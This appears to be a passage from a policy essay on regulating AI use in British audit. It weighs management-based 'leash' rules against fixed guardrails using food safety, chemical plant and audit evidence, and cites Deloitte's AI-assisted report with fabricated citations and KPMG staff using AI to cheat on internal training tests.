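In November the FRC issued guidance warning that auditors could compromise their independence by passing on what AI had told them about a client, especially if the work was not part of the audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). In December it published two papers to help firms design controls in proportion to their risks. Umesh reports that one gives examples of evidence that a firm has carried out its monitoring and that its controls work.

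### The argument for leashes

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the general case for requiring firms to manage their own AI. Guardrails are fixed rules, and a regulator who writes one must know in advance what it needs to prevent. This is difficult with AI because systems differ in their design, uses and possible harms, all of which change quickly. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, a ban on using race as a variable won't stop a model from using postcode as a proxy for race.

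Coglianese and Crum accept that a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same performance test as any other brakes, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test. In a companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they argue that liability after harm is also a weak option because monitoring and enforcement are difficult.

Coglianese and Crum would make firms document what each AI system is for, identify how it might fail, take precautions, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators and outside auditors could review these records. They compare such rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but works only if somebody holds the other end. They would still allow fixed rules for specific, well-understood dangers.

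This argument is convincing for a chatbot that auditors use for everything from research to drafting, but weaker for journal testing, which resembles the brakes. The FRC could build a set of ledgers containing known frauds and run every large firm's tool on them. It would have to keep the ledgers secret and change them regularly, or firms would tune their tools to the test as truck makers tuned their engines. The variety of AI doesn't rule out outcome tests for narrower tasks within a profession.

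### Meat, chemicals and the problem of paperwork

Coglianese and Lazer examined management rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The record in food is encouraging. Government tests found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses before American poultry plants had to plan their own controls, and on around 11% in the first years afterwards. But the 1996 rule that required this planning also set maximum contamination rates, which are outcome rules, so planning may not explain the whole drop. Coglianese and Crum cite a later study that linked similar planning rules to fewer cases of foodborne illness.

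A 2007 study by Lori Bennear found that toxic releases fell more in states that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution than in other states, even though the laws, like the one in Massachusetts, generally required a plan and not a reduction. The effect diminished over time. A firm probably finds its cheapest improvements when it first has to look for them, and writing the plan can later become routine.

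Rules that make firms manage their own risks can fail badly. Since 1992 American plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals have had to analyse their hazards and write safety procedures. The rule covered BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Federal investigators found that in the previous ten years the workplace safety regulator had carried out only nine thorough planned inspections of such programmes, none of them at a refinery. BP had also assumed the plant was safe because ordinary injuries were falling. An audit firm makes the same mistake if it takes the absence of scandals as proof that its audits are good.

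Coglianese and Crum recognise that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions". British audit provides some evidence of a gap between systems and results. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that most of the largest firms are strengthening their quality systems, but this does not always lead to consistently good audits. The share of inspected audits needing no more than limited improvements was the same as the year before. Better systems may take time to affect results, and the 116 inspected audits are too few to reveal a small improvement. Still, the figures are a good reason for the FRC to keep inspecting individual audits as well as systems.

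The FRC finds a persistent gap between the largest and smallest firms, particularly in how much they invest in quality systems. Small firms are also more likely to buy their AI tools, and may be unable to learn how the supplier built or tested them. The FRC lets such firms rely on independent assurance about the tool, so their own documentation then depends on someone else's.

### Deloitte's refund and KPMG's training test

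Consulting reports have no equivalent of the FRC's inspections. In 2025 the Australian government published an A$440,000 report by Deloitte on the computer system that automatically penalises some welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book his colleague had never written. He found about 20 errors, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI, and in October it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, as the Associated Press reported. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

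The recommendations may well have been sound, but readers had less reason to trust them once they knew that nobody had checked the sources. Fabricated references are as easy to check as in court filings, and Deloitte could have found them before delivery. Rudge found them only because the government had published the report and he knew the field. An outside reader could not check an audit this way because working papers are confidential.

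In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer questions in an internal course about using AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025.

Training is one of the safeguards that the FRC's guidance relies on, because people who review AI output need to know how it fails. A partner who lets AI take the test has complied in form only. KPMG's own monitoring caught this, which is how a management rule should work, although nobody knows how many other cases it missed. The PCAOB had already fined KPMG Australia US$450,000 in 2021 after more than 1,100 staff were involved in sharing answers to training tests.

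Until KPMG discovered the cheating, an inspector reading its training records would have seen that the partner had passed. A better test would be to pick a real audit and ask the people who worked on it why the tool flagged one transaction and not another, because understanding is much harder to fake in conversation than on a form. The FRC's example already expects auditors to understand why the tool flagged the entries it did.
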